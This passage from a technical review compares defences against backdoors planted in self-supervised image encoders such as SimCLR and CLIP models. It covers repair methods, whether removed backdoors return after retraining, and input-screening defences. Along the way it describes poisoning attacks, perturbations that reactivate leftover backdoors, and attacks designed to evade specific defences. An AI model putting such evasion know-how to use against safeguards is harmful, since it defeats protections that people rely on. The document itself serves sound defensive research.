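Peng and colleagues gave each defence 5% of the clean training images and tested it on SimCLR encoders with BadEncoder or CTRL backdoors. Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse for poisoning attacks such as CTRL, so it was not intended for BadEncoder. Most tests used linear probes on other datasets. On the CTRL encoders' own datasets, Peng and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an image the most common class among the labelled images with the most similar features.

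The table averages their results over all the classifiers. Cells give ACC, then ASR, in percent, and the last column gives only ACC.

| Defence | BadEncoder (6 classifiers) | CTRL (8 classifiers) | No backdoor (6 classifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 / 99.2 | 66.4 / 55.3 | 79.7 |
| MCR | 73.6 / 18.4 | 63.8 / 33.2 | 75.7 |
| SSL-Cleanse | 71.9 / 3.9 | 63.2 / 3.4 | 74.0 |
| TSC | 72.6 / 4.9 | 64.0 / 3.1 | 74.7 |

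Searching for the trigger made almost no difference to the averages. SSL-Cleanse had the lower ASR in five of the six BadEncoder tests, while TSC had the higher ACC in four. Against CTRL, SSL-Cleanse had the lower ASR in all four tests of the CIFAR-10 encoder, and TSC had the lower ASR in three of the four tests of the ImageNet-100 encoder. The results have no error margins, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that either method is better.

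Retraining on clean images is not always enough. MCR also does this, but CTRL kept more than half of its original ASR. TSC's un-alignment step probably explains part of its advantage over MCR, but TSC also trains four curves instead of one.

SSL-Cleanse and TSC each seem to have left part of a CTRL backdoor in place. The attack on the CIFAR-10 encoder targeted airplanes, so Peng and colleagues added a class of airplane photographs to SVHN, which otherwise contains only house numbers. A classifier should almost never mistake a house number for an airplane. It did so for 0.24% of triggered images after SSL-Cleanse and 7.42% after TSC. For the ImageNet-100 encoder, where the target was a fish called a tench, the rate was higher after SSL-Cleanse (10.04%) than after TSC (1.21%). All four rates are low enough to pass Peng and colleagues' 15% threshold.

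The strength of the CTRL attack is unclear, because Peng and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 5% with the results but 0.5% in their description of the settings. On ImageNet-100, 5% can't be right, because CTRL poisons only images of the target class, and each class makes up about 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10 both rates are possible, but 5% fits better with the ASR before any defence, which was 93.84%, compared with the 85.3% that Li and colleagues measured. The higher rate could favour TSC, because Peng and colleagues found in tests on classifiers that TSC removes a backdoor more easily when the attacker has poisoned more of the data.

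Removing BadEncoder reduced accuracy more than removing CTRL did. TSC lost 4.8 points on BadEncoder and 2.4 on CTRL, while SSL-Cleanse lost 5.5 and 3.2. The opposite would be expected if contrastive poisoning attacks such as CTRL intertwine the backdoor with ordinary features. The encoders differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support that prediction.

### Re-testing SSL-Cleanse

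Peng and colleagues had no reason to make SSL-Cleanse look good, so the low ASRs they measured for it are more convincing. The developers of the planted-trigger defence had found SSL-Cleanse much less effective. Of the three teams that tested SSL-Cleanse, two found that it works well, and one of those two developed it.

It reduced accuracy by more than the one point or so that Zheng and colleagues had reported. In the test by Peng and colleagues, the CTRL encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell 4.6 points, from 84.66% to 80.05%. Some of this gap may come from different classifiers or from less careful tuning of a competing method.

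SSL-Cleanse also lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points in all six tests of encoders without a backdoor. Its detector should have found no backdoor in most of these encoders and left them unchanged, so Peng and colleagues probably skipped detection and always unlearned the recovered triggers. If so, their results support skipping it, since SSL-Cleanse missed no backdoored encoder and brought every ASR to about 10% or less. The drawback is that clean encoders lose accuracy, as they also do with TSC.

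Peng and colleagues left SSL-Cleanse out of their CLIP test, saying that its unlearning relies on SimCLR training. That reason seems weak, since Zheng and colleagues also used SSL-Cleanse on encoders trained with BYOL and MoCo V2. SSL-Cleanse's frozen targets might keep CLIP's image features matched to the text encoder without any captions, so testing it there would have been informative.

### Labelled defences on a finished classifier

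A team with labels for its task could attach a classifier to the encoder and run I-BAU or SAU on the whole network. Peng and colleagues tried this against BadEncoder, with labels for 5% of each downstream training set. Average ACC fell from 77.4% to 39.3% with I-BAU and to 34.9% with SAU.

For the CIFAR-10 encoder with a traffic-sign classifier, TSC left an ACC of 77.57% and an ASR of 1.68%, compared with 22.36% and 15.10% for I-BAU and 47.45% and 5.52% for SAU. TSC was better on both measures, even though it used no labels. Peng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training damages the features the encoder learned without labels.

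The test put the labelled methods at a disadvantage, because five percent of the labelled STL-10 training images is only 250 images, and Peng and colleagues kept the settings they had used for ordinary classifiers. A defender with labels would notice such a collapse and try gentler settings. Still, having a few hundred labels doesn't make I-BAU a safe choice for an encoder. The results also suggest that matching labelled defences, as CBD's developers claim to do, can be a low standard for encoders.

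### Other comparisons between defences

Han, Sun and colleagues compared MIMIC with seven other defences, but not SSL-Cleanse, giving each 2,000 clean images. They had to adapt all seven, mostly from methods for classifiers. The table shows averages over six pairs of encoder and downstream dataset. For "DECREE + unlearning", they used the DECREE detector to recover a trigger and then tried to remove its effect. MEDIC is a distillation defence that, like MIMIC, copies knowledge into a fresh network.

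| Defence | BadEncoder, ACC / ASR | SSL-Backdoor, ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30 / 97.67 | 72.92 / 50.68 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.17 / 17.54 | 70.37 / 16.94 |
| ANP | 69.29 / 32.49 | 70.70 / 13.74 |
| DECREE + unlearning | 68.71 / 78.10 | 65.91 / 14.71 |
| MEDIC | 65.79 / 13.95 | 66.28 / 10.57 |
| MIMIC | 76.77 / 8.14 | 74.46 / 9.84 |

Plain fine-tuning removed most of the BadEncoder backdoor but lowered accuracy by eight points. Part of the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after fine-tuning comes from SVHN, where even a clean encoder has a high ASR. Much of MIMIC's advantage over fine-tuning is therefore in accuracy.

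The DECREE result looks like strong evidence against searching for triggers, because DECREE detects BadEncoder better than it detects any other attack. Han, Sun and colleagues blame the poor quality of the recovered trigger, which they attribute partly to DECREE searching only once, on a fixed encoder. But SSL-Cleanse also searches only once, and it worked against BadEncoder when Peng and colleagues tested it.

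The problem may lie in the adaptation itself. Han, Sun and colleagues write that they reduced the similarity between clean images and images with the recovered trigger, but unlearning should increase it so that the trigger no longer changes the features. This may be only a mistake in the description. However, in one test the attack success rate rose from 91.24% before the defence to 98.44% after it, which training in the wrong direction could cause.

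SSLDefender uses a similar search and removed nearly all of BadEncoder's backdoor in its developers' tests, so a failed adaptation of DECREE is only weak evidence against the approach.

SSL-Cleanse repairs the encoder and doesn't need the poisoned dataset, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed SSLDefender, wrongly class it with methods that filter poisoned images out of a dataset and retrain. They conclude that such methods are ineffective against BadEncoder, whereas Peng and colleagues found that SSL-Cleanse reduced BadEncoder's average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.9%. Zhang and colleagues also had to use NAD to rebuild an earlier distillation defence for encoders, because that defence's developers had not released their code. A poor result for the rebuilt version would be weak evidence about the original.

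### What each defence needs

The next table lists the practical requirements. The data amounts are those the developers used in their main tests, not the minimum. The accuracy losses without an asterisk come from the test by Peng and colleagues, with BadEncoder first and CTRL second, and can be compared with each other. Those with an asterisk come from separate tests and cannot be compared with any other figure in the column.

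| Defence | Clean images | Captions | Original training method | Trigger | Attacks tested | Points of ACC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Cleanse | 5–10% of training data | No | No | Reconstructed | SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, BadEncoder | 5.5 / 3.2; 1.2* |
| Planted trigger | 10% of training data | No | No | Planted by the defender | Four, including BadEncoder and CTRL | 1.7* |
| SSLDefender | 5% of training data | No | Some way to fine-tune without labels | Reconstructed | BadEncoder and several poisoning attacks | 0 to 10* |
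| MIMIC | 2,000 | No | A contrastive loss | None | BadEncoder, SSL-Backdoor | None on average* |
| TSC | 5% of training data | Only for CLIP | Yes | None | BadEncoder, CTRL | 4.8 / 2.4 |
| BI-BAU for CLIP | 50,000 | Yes | CLIP's loss | Simulated | BadNets, BadCLIP | No exact figure* |

The attack column is not fully comparable either, because teams used different versions of the same attack. For example, Han, Sun and colleagues strengthened SSL-Backdoor by letting the attacker use more than half the images of the downstream target class.

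MIMIC may have left less of the backdoor than TSC did, even though its reported ASR is higher. The two can be compared indirectly, since both teams attacked a CIFAR-10 encoder with BadEncoder and tested it on STL-10. MIMIC finished with an ACC of 72.22% and an ASR of 8.86%, and TSC with 71.11% and 4.44%. But Han, Sun and colleagues appear to count images of the target class, trucks, in MIMIC's ASR. In a test set with ten equal classes, correctly recognised trucks would account for about seven of those 8.86 points at that accuracy.

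For the team with several thousand photographs and a SimCLR encoder, the choice depends mainly on whether the provider documented the training method. If it did, TSC and SSL-Cleanse are about equally good options on the evidence so far. If the encoder is an anonymous upload, SSL-Cleanse is the better-supported choice because it doesn't need the original training loss.

### Settings that someone chose with labels

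None of these defences uses class labels in its training steps for a SimCLR encoder, but their developers used labels and real triggers to choose settings. These settings were TSC's curve point and number of rounds, MIMIC's loss weights, and how often SSL-Cleanse adds a trigger during unlearning.

Even the estimate of the number of clusters depends partly on labels. Zheng and colleagues could confirm that 100 was right for ImageNet-100 because they knew the number of classes. A defender who has only unlabelled photographs cannot tell from the curve whether smoothing it over three values or five gives the better estimate.

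These choices matter more because no single setting works everywhere. For TSC, Peng and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet-100. They fine-tuned SimCLR encoders briefly after each round, but not CLIP encoders. A defender with a different encoder has to guess which settings to copy.

The right number of rounds also seems to depend on the attack, including its poisoning rate, which a defender doesn't know. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with 10% of the data poisoned, one or two rounds of TSC were enough against some attacks. With 1% poisoned, TSC needed three rounds to work against all the attacks.

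Although the team has no labels for its own photographs, it can recover some of this missing information by training a linear probe on a public labelled dataset, such as STL-10, before and after the defence. This would reveal a collapse like the one after I-BAU, but not a loss specific to the team's own kind of image, such as the damage TSC did to CLIP's recognition of traffic signs.

Estimating the attack success rate (ASR) is harder. The team could plant its own backdoor and use the public labels to tune a defence against it, as Wu and Wang suggest for ANP. The attacker's backdoor may need a stronger setting, so this would only rule out settings that are plainly too weak.

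### Who vouches for the clean images

A defender also needs someone to guarantee that the images contain no triggers. Peng and colleagues, like Han, Sun and colleagues, assume access to a small clean part of the training data. After a poisoning attack, that is difficult to obtain. Suppose the attacker poisoned 0.5% of a large training set and the defender draws 2,500 images from it at random. The sample will contain 12.5 poisoned images on average. The chance that it contains none is

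$$0.995^{2500} \approx 0.000004$$

or about four in a million. A person could spot some patches by eye, but not CTRL's faint frequency pattern. After BadEncoder the risk is lower, because that attacker alters the encoder directly and may never have touched the data that trained it.

The harm depends on which images carry the trigger. Poisoned images left over from SSL-Backdoor or CTRL are real images of the target class, such as trucks, with the trigger added. If TSC trains on them with the contrastive loss, it repeats the original attack on a small scale. It also trains its curve to preserve the features of triggered trucks, although the curve is meant to leave the region where the trigger works. Peng and colleagues attribute part of TSC's success to training only on benign images, but they did not test what happens when a few are poisoned.

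An attacker who expects a defence could instead post triggered images of every class. A triggered ship would be worse than a triggered truck for any defence that copies the suspect encoder's features, such as SSL-Cleanse or MIMIC. The encoder gives the triggered ship the features of a truck, and the defence would then treat those features as correct.

It is therefore surprising that MIMIC worked when a quarter of the images it used were poisoned. In a set of 2,000 images, 500 would carry the trigger, and the clone loss trains the student to copy the teacher's response to each of them. The attention loss may counteract this. Han, Sun and colleagues don't specify whether the trigger was on images of the target class only or of all classes, so it is hard to know which kind of contamination MIMIC can tolerate.

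Photographs the team took itself are the safest source of clean images, but they may not resemble the encoder's training data. In SSLDefender's tests, such a mismatch lowered accuracy and left more of the backdoor in place. A random sample of the original data would match better, but after a poisoning attack it would almost certainly contain the trigger. If the team has to choose, its own photographs are probably better, because it can measure some of the lost accuracy with public labelled data but has no comparable check for a trigger it has never seen.

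## Whether removal lasts, and the case for screening inputs instead

The ASR after a repair describes the encoder only at that moment, and a team may later change the encoder. It may fine-tune it on photographs collected next year, and an attacker who posts images online could get a few triggered ones into that collection. If the repair only suppressed the backdoor, a little training may bring it back. A repair is durable if the backdoor does not return after further training of this kind or after attacks on whatever remains of it.

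### Retraining a repaired classifier

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested durability by retraining repaired classifiers on a small amount of the original poisoned data. They planted backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, then repaired them with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST or BTI-DBF. FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the classifier on clean labelled images, and BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the classifier to ignore it.

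They then trained each repaired classifier for five passes over 1,000 images. The number of images carrying the trigger was less than 1% of the number in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

Any network will learn a backdoor from enough triggered images, so the test needs a comparison. After the same retraining, ASR stayed low both in classifiers that had never had a backdoor and in those repaired by "exact purification", which means fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but the result shows that a durable repair is possible. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, exact purification cut the average ASR from 99.09% to 1.34%, and retraining raised it only to 2.22%.

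None of the five realistic defences held up this well. Attack success rates were very low after the repair but rose quickly during retraining. Against ANP and FST, which had looked among the best defences, attacks regained about 82% and 85% on average.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same test in 2026 on BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. The ASR returned to above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted. SAU had removed nearly every backdoor in the ImageNet100 tests by Peng and colleagues, so a good result on the usual measure is evidently weak evidence that the removal will last. Zhu and colleagues report encouraging results for BI-BAU, which keeps the ASR low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor, but they developed the method themselves.

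An attacker may also be able to exploit a leftover backdoor without changing the repaired model. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to each triggered image, so that the repaired classifier would respond as its retrained version does. The perturbations raised the ASR by 66 points on average but had little effect on clean classifiers, so they seem to exploit something the backdoor left behind.

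They describe this as an attack that needs only queries. However, the small network learns from the outputs of a retrained model, and an attacker needs a repaired model's weights to produce that retrained model. An attacker without the team's weights could make perturbations using another repaired model and hope that they transfer. When Min and colleagues tested perturbations made for one defence on models repaired by other defences, the average ASR was 32.1%. The attack is much weaker in this case, but the rate is still too high for a model that is supposed to be clean.

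### Why the backdoor comes back

Two repairs can have the same ASR and leave very different amounts of the backdoor in the weights. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, one that detects ships and one that detects the trigger, a defence could set the weight between the trigger neuron and the "truck" output to zero. A triggered ship, with the input $(1, 1)$, then gets the scores $(1, 0)$, so the network classifies it as a ship. But the trigger neuron still responds to the trigger, so the gradient starts to restore the weight as soon as training includes a triggered ship labelled "truck".

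If the defence had instead set the trigger neuron's incoming weights to zero, clean and triggered ships would produce the same hidden values, $(1, 0)$, and that neuron would receive no gradient. Retraining could not make this network treat the two images differently.

Min and colleagues looked for the difference in the geometry of the weights. They took the straight line between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the repaired weights $W_1$,

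$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and measured the ASR at points along it. For the ordinary defences, the ASR climbed above 20% once $t$ fell below 0.5. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until $t$ fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. They conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, at a point where the trigger has just ceased to work, and that a little retraining is enough to push the weights back.

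They also conclude that repaired and backdoored models lie in different loss basins, because the error on triggered images rises between them. The rise itself adds little, because the error is near zero at the backdoored end and near 100% at the repaired end, so it has to rise somewhere. Where it rises is informative, but the location may be a symptom of durability more than its cause, since exact purification also differs from the other methods in training on the real trigger.

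### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose is to keep pushing after the trigger has stopped working. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct a trigger, then trains on clean images and on images with that trigger, all correctly labelled. Before each update, it takes a step of length $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored weights, and computes the gradient there:

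$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. An implementation has to handle the first update separately because training starts at $W = W_0$, where the fraction is undefined.

Suppose the backdoored weights are $(3, 2)$ and the trigger works whenever the second weight exceeds 1. Ordinary unlearning might stop at $(3, 0.9)$, where the trigger fails and the gradient of the loss is small. With $\rho = 0.5$, PAM computes the gradient at $(3, 1.4)$ instead. The trigger still works there, so the gradient keeps pushing the second weight down until it is below 0.5. Retraining then has to move the weight further before the trigger works again.

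The table shows the results with 5% of the data poisoned. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in percent, averaged over three or four attacks.

| Classifier | No defence | After PAM | After PAM and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57 / 99.09 | 92.68 / 2.24 | 92.35 / 4.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14 / 99.38 | 92.38 / 1.23 | 91.79 / 4.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60 / 96.32 | 87.76 / 1.43 | 86.42 / 4.52 |
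| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83 / 97.30 | 75.56 / 0.21 | 75.53 / 0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10 / 98.63 | 68.23 / 1.56 | 67.74 / 7.48 |

PAM is far more durable than the five defences in the original test, though it is weaker in some cases than its averages suggest. Against SSBA, the ASR after retraining was about 14% on both Tiny-ImageNet and the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. PAM lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet.

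Zhu and colleagues object that PAM can only be as good as the trigger from BTI-DBF, which struggles with attacks that mix clean and backdoor features. Choosing $\rho$ is also difficult. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this. For practical use, they advise choosing $\rho$ so that accuracy stays above a set level, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

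### What this means for a repaired encoder

Min and colleagues tested classifiers, and the defences that failed in Zhu and colleagues' test are also classifier defences. The low ASRs for SSL-Cleanse, MIMIC and TSC were measured straight after the encoders were repaired, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a repaired encoder and a clean one on the same images, a few of them containing the trigger, and comparing the ASRs of classifiers built on each.

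SSL-Cleanse seems the most likely to fail such a test. Like BTI-DBF, whose repair didn't last, it starts from the suspect's weights, reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it. TSC, at its recommended settings, also stays fairly close to the suspect's weights. MIMIC trains its student from random weights, so a few steps of retraining can't simply return it to the suspect's weights. But starting from the suspect's weights doesn't always make a repair fail, since exact purification starts there too. And a student trained from random weights can still inherit part of a backdoor through clean images.

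PAM's step backwards doesn't itself need labels, so a defender could add it to SSL-Cleanse by computing the unlearning loss at weights slightly closer to the suspect encoder's, with the frozen encoder's features as targets. The results for classifiers make this worth trying, but they don't show that it would work for self-supervised encoders.

A team can also reduce the risk by freezing the repaired weights and training only linear classifiers on top, which prevents anyone from retraining the backdoor into the encoder. An attacker who poisons a classifier's labelled data could still benefit if the trigger can be detected from the encoder's features.

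### An attack designed to survive TSC

An attacker can also prepare for a particular defence. Peng and colleagues tested TSC against an encoder trained so that the networks on TSC's curve would stay backdoored. After TSC, the attack success rate was between 1.90% and 6.13% in six SimCLR settings.

This test rules out one obvious way round the defence, but it can't establish that TSC resists attackers who know about it. A different attack, or the same one with other settings, might still succeed. TSC's developers also designed the attack themselves, and they had less reason than a real attacker to keep trying after it failed.

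This result calls for some caution, because the special attack's extra training may have achieved nothing. Ordinary BadEncoder backdoors, made without TSC in mind, left ASRs of 1.68% to 10.26%, and the special attack's highest ASR was no higher. TSC may be hard to anticipate, because the attacker has to guess which clean images will shape the curve, or the attacker's training may never have reached its goal. A stronger test would first confirm that the backdoor survives on curves the attacker has trained, and then check whether it survives on the defender's.

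The test also does not cover retraining. An encoder could have an ASR of 2% after TSC and still regain its backdoor when retrained with 25 triggered images.

### Comparing the encoder with independent ones

Some researchers leave the suspect weights alone and screen each image as it arrives. The Platonic Representation Defense, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, relies on the tendency of large encoders to represent the same images as similar, even when they were trained separately on different data and with different methods. If a suspect encoder places a photograph near images of trucks and two independent encoders place it near images of ships, the suspect encoder's representation is probably wrong.

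The features of different encoders have different lengths and axes, so the defender can't compare them directly. Chen and colleagues train a transformer that takes in the suspect's features and those of $K$ trusted reference encoders and turns them into comparable vectors $h^s$ and $h^{r_1}, \dots, h^{r_K}$. It then computes an energy $E$, which is low when the vectors agree:

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(h^s, h^{r_k}\big) + \beta$$

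Training adjusts the transformer and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on clean, unlabelled images. The energy should be low when the suspect and reference features come from the same photograph, and high when they come from different ones. An image of a ship with the trigger resembles a mismatched pair, because the suspect encoder returns the features of a truck while the reference encoders return those of a ship.

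A high energy can serve as an alarm, but the defender may also want a usable classification of the image. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second version of the network to remove noise from the suspect's features, using the references as a guide. At test time, this network produces a feature vector consistent with what the references extracted from the image, and the downstream classifier uses it in place of the suspect's features.

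The defence was tested on a self-supervised vision transformer with seven kinds of backdoor, using DINOv2 and the image part of SigLIP2 as references. The average ASR fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. The weakest result was an ASR of about 18% for the Noisy-Alignment attack. For two attacks on CLIP, the ASR fell to zero.

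All seven backdoors were strong. Chen and colleagues planted them by further training a finished encoder, and even SSL-Backdoor, which is often weak, almost always succeeded here. A weaker backdoor that shifts the features less may be harder to notice, although it would also do less harm.

The theory behind the alarm offers limited reassurance. Chen and colleagues show that the share of mismatched combinations that escape detection is at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the average energy gap between mismatched and matched combinations and $\kappa$ describes how widely the energies spread. If the defender knows only that all energies lie in a range of width $w$, then $\kappa^2 = w^2/4$. The gap can't exceed $w$, so the bound is never lower than $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%. It becomes useful only if the energies cluster much more tightly than that. The bound also covers only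 random mismatches, whereas an attacker chooses where the triggered features go.

The defence depends on references that the attack doesn't affect. In a test with four references, the attack success rate stayed at zero when the attack also affected any one of three of them, including DINOv2, but rose to 25.7% when it affected the fourth, SigLIP2. When it affected both DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the rate was 70.3%. Adding references therefore gives less protection than their number suggests if the defence relies mostly on one of them.

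A team with two trustworthy encoders to use as references may have little reason to keep the suspect one. The slight gain in clean accuracy probably comes from the references, which suggests that they are at least as capable on these images. The defence makes more sense for a team that has already built many classifiers on the suspect encoder's features, or that needs an encoder specialised in images the public ones handle badly. On those images, though, the references would also be a less reliable check on the suspect one.

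### Redrawing the image from its features

*DEFUSE*, from August 2026, checks an encoder's features by turning them back into a picture. All five researchers behind the Platonic defence also worked on it. The defender fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public text-to-image model, to accept the suspect encoder's features in place of text. If the encoder is given an ordinary photograph of a ship, the generator should draw another ship. If the photograph contains the trigger, the encoder outputs the features of a truck, and the generator draws a truck.

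The new picture won't match the original pixel by pixel, since features discard details such as the exact position of objects. The defender therefore compares the meaning of the two images with a trusted encoder $\phi$, again DINOv2:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the suspect encoder and $G$ is the generator. A score below a threshold marks the image as suspicious.

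Its developers tested the method on seven attacks. Recall is the share of triggered images that it flagged, and precision is the share of flagged images that really had a trigger. The last column is an estimate of how many clean images it flagged, calculated from recall and precision assuming that half the test images had a trigger. The weakest detectors in the same comparison had a precision of about 50%, which fits that assumption.

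| Attack | Recall | Precision | Clean images flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | 20% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 23% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 20% |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 17% |
| DRUPE (a stealthier BadEncoder) | 80.2% | 84.7% | 14% |
| CLIP Backdoor (false captions) | 98.0% | 92.3% | 8% |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 19% |

These results are much better than those of the four other detectors tested, except for one that did equally well on CLIP Backdoor. But triggered images are rare in normal use, so most flagged images would be clean. If ten images in 10,000 carried a CTRL trigger, a detector with these rates would catch about eight of them and flag about 2,250 clean ones.

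A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more triggers. When 1% of the images in a dataset contained triggers and DEFUSE could discard no more than 10% of the dataset, it found 44% of the SSL-Backdoor images and 39% of the BadEncoder images. Training an extra classifier using 10,000 clean images raised both figures above 99%. That helps with cleaning a dataset, where there are many triggered images to learn from, but it is less clear that it would help with images arriving one at a time.

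The team's assorted photographs may also be harder to screen than the test images. The developers found that crowded scenes, ambiguous objects and pictures with text tend to get low scores even when they are clean. But the generator doesn't have to be trained on the kind of image it will screen. After fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs, it did well at separating clean from triggered chest X-rays, satellite images and pictures of skin lesions. It also tolerated up to 30,000 triggered images in its training data, about 3% of the total, so it depends less on someone checking every training image.

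An attacker who knows about the check can add faint noise that makes the redrawn image look more like the original. This reduced the AUROC, the probability that a clean image scores higher than a triggered one, to 0.78. Adding random noise to the incoming images brought it back to 0.90, but an attacker who expected that noise could account for it too.

### What screening costs

Repairing an encoder takes extra computation once, and the encoder then runs as fast as before. Screening inputs takes extra computation for every image. DEFUSE runs a large image generator for 30 steps per image, although 20 were enough in one test. The Platonic defence runs two extra encoders, and its purifier called its network 36 times per image in a setting that saves computation. The dimensions of that network imply about 340 million weights, though it handles only three vectors at a time. Faster two-step settings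 worked against one attack, but against another they cut accuracy on triggered images to 11.2%.

Screening also leaves the backdoor in place. Anyone who copies the encoder without the screen gets a working backdoor, so a team that wants to publish or share its encoder needs to remove the backdoor. Both screens are trained on one encoder's features, so a team that fine-tunes the encoder would probably have to retrain its screen.

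In return, the defender doesn't need the encoder's weights. A customer who pays for features through an online service can't run TSC or SSL-Cleanse, but can screen what the service returns. Screening also spares the defender from altering an encoder on suspicion of a backdoor, which lowers accuracy even if the encoder is clean. The Platonic purifier seems to avoid that loss. DEFUSE can purify an input too, by replacing it with a partly redrawn version, but the classifier then recognised only 22% to 28% of triggered images, so DEFUSE is better used to reject them.

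A screen could also help the team repair the encoder later. Exact purification lasted because it used the real trigger, which the team doesn't have. If a screen flags an image and a person finds the same odd patch on several others, the team can paste that patch onto its clean photographs and train the encoder to give each patched photograph the features of its unpatched version. For an invisible trigger like CTRL's, the team would first need some way to extract the pattern from the flagged images.
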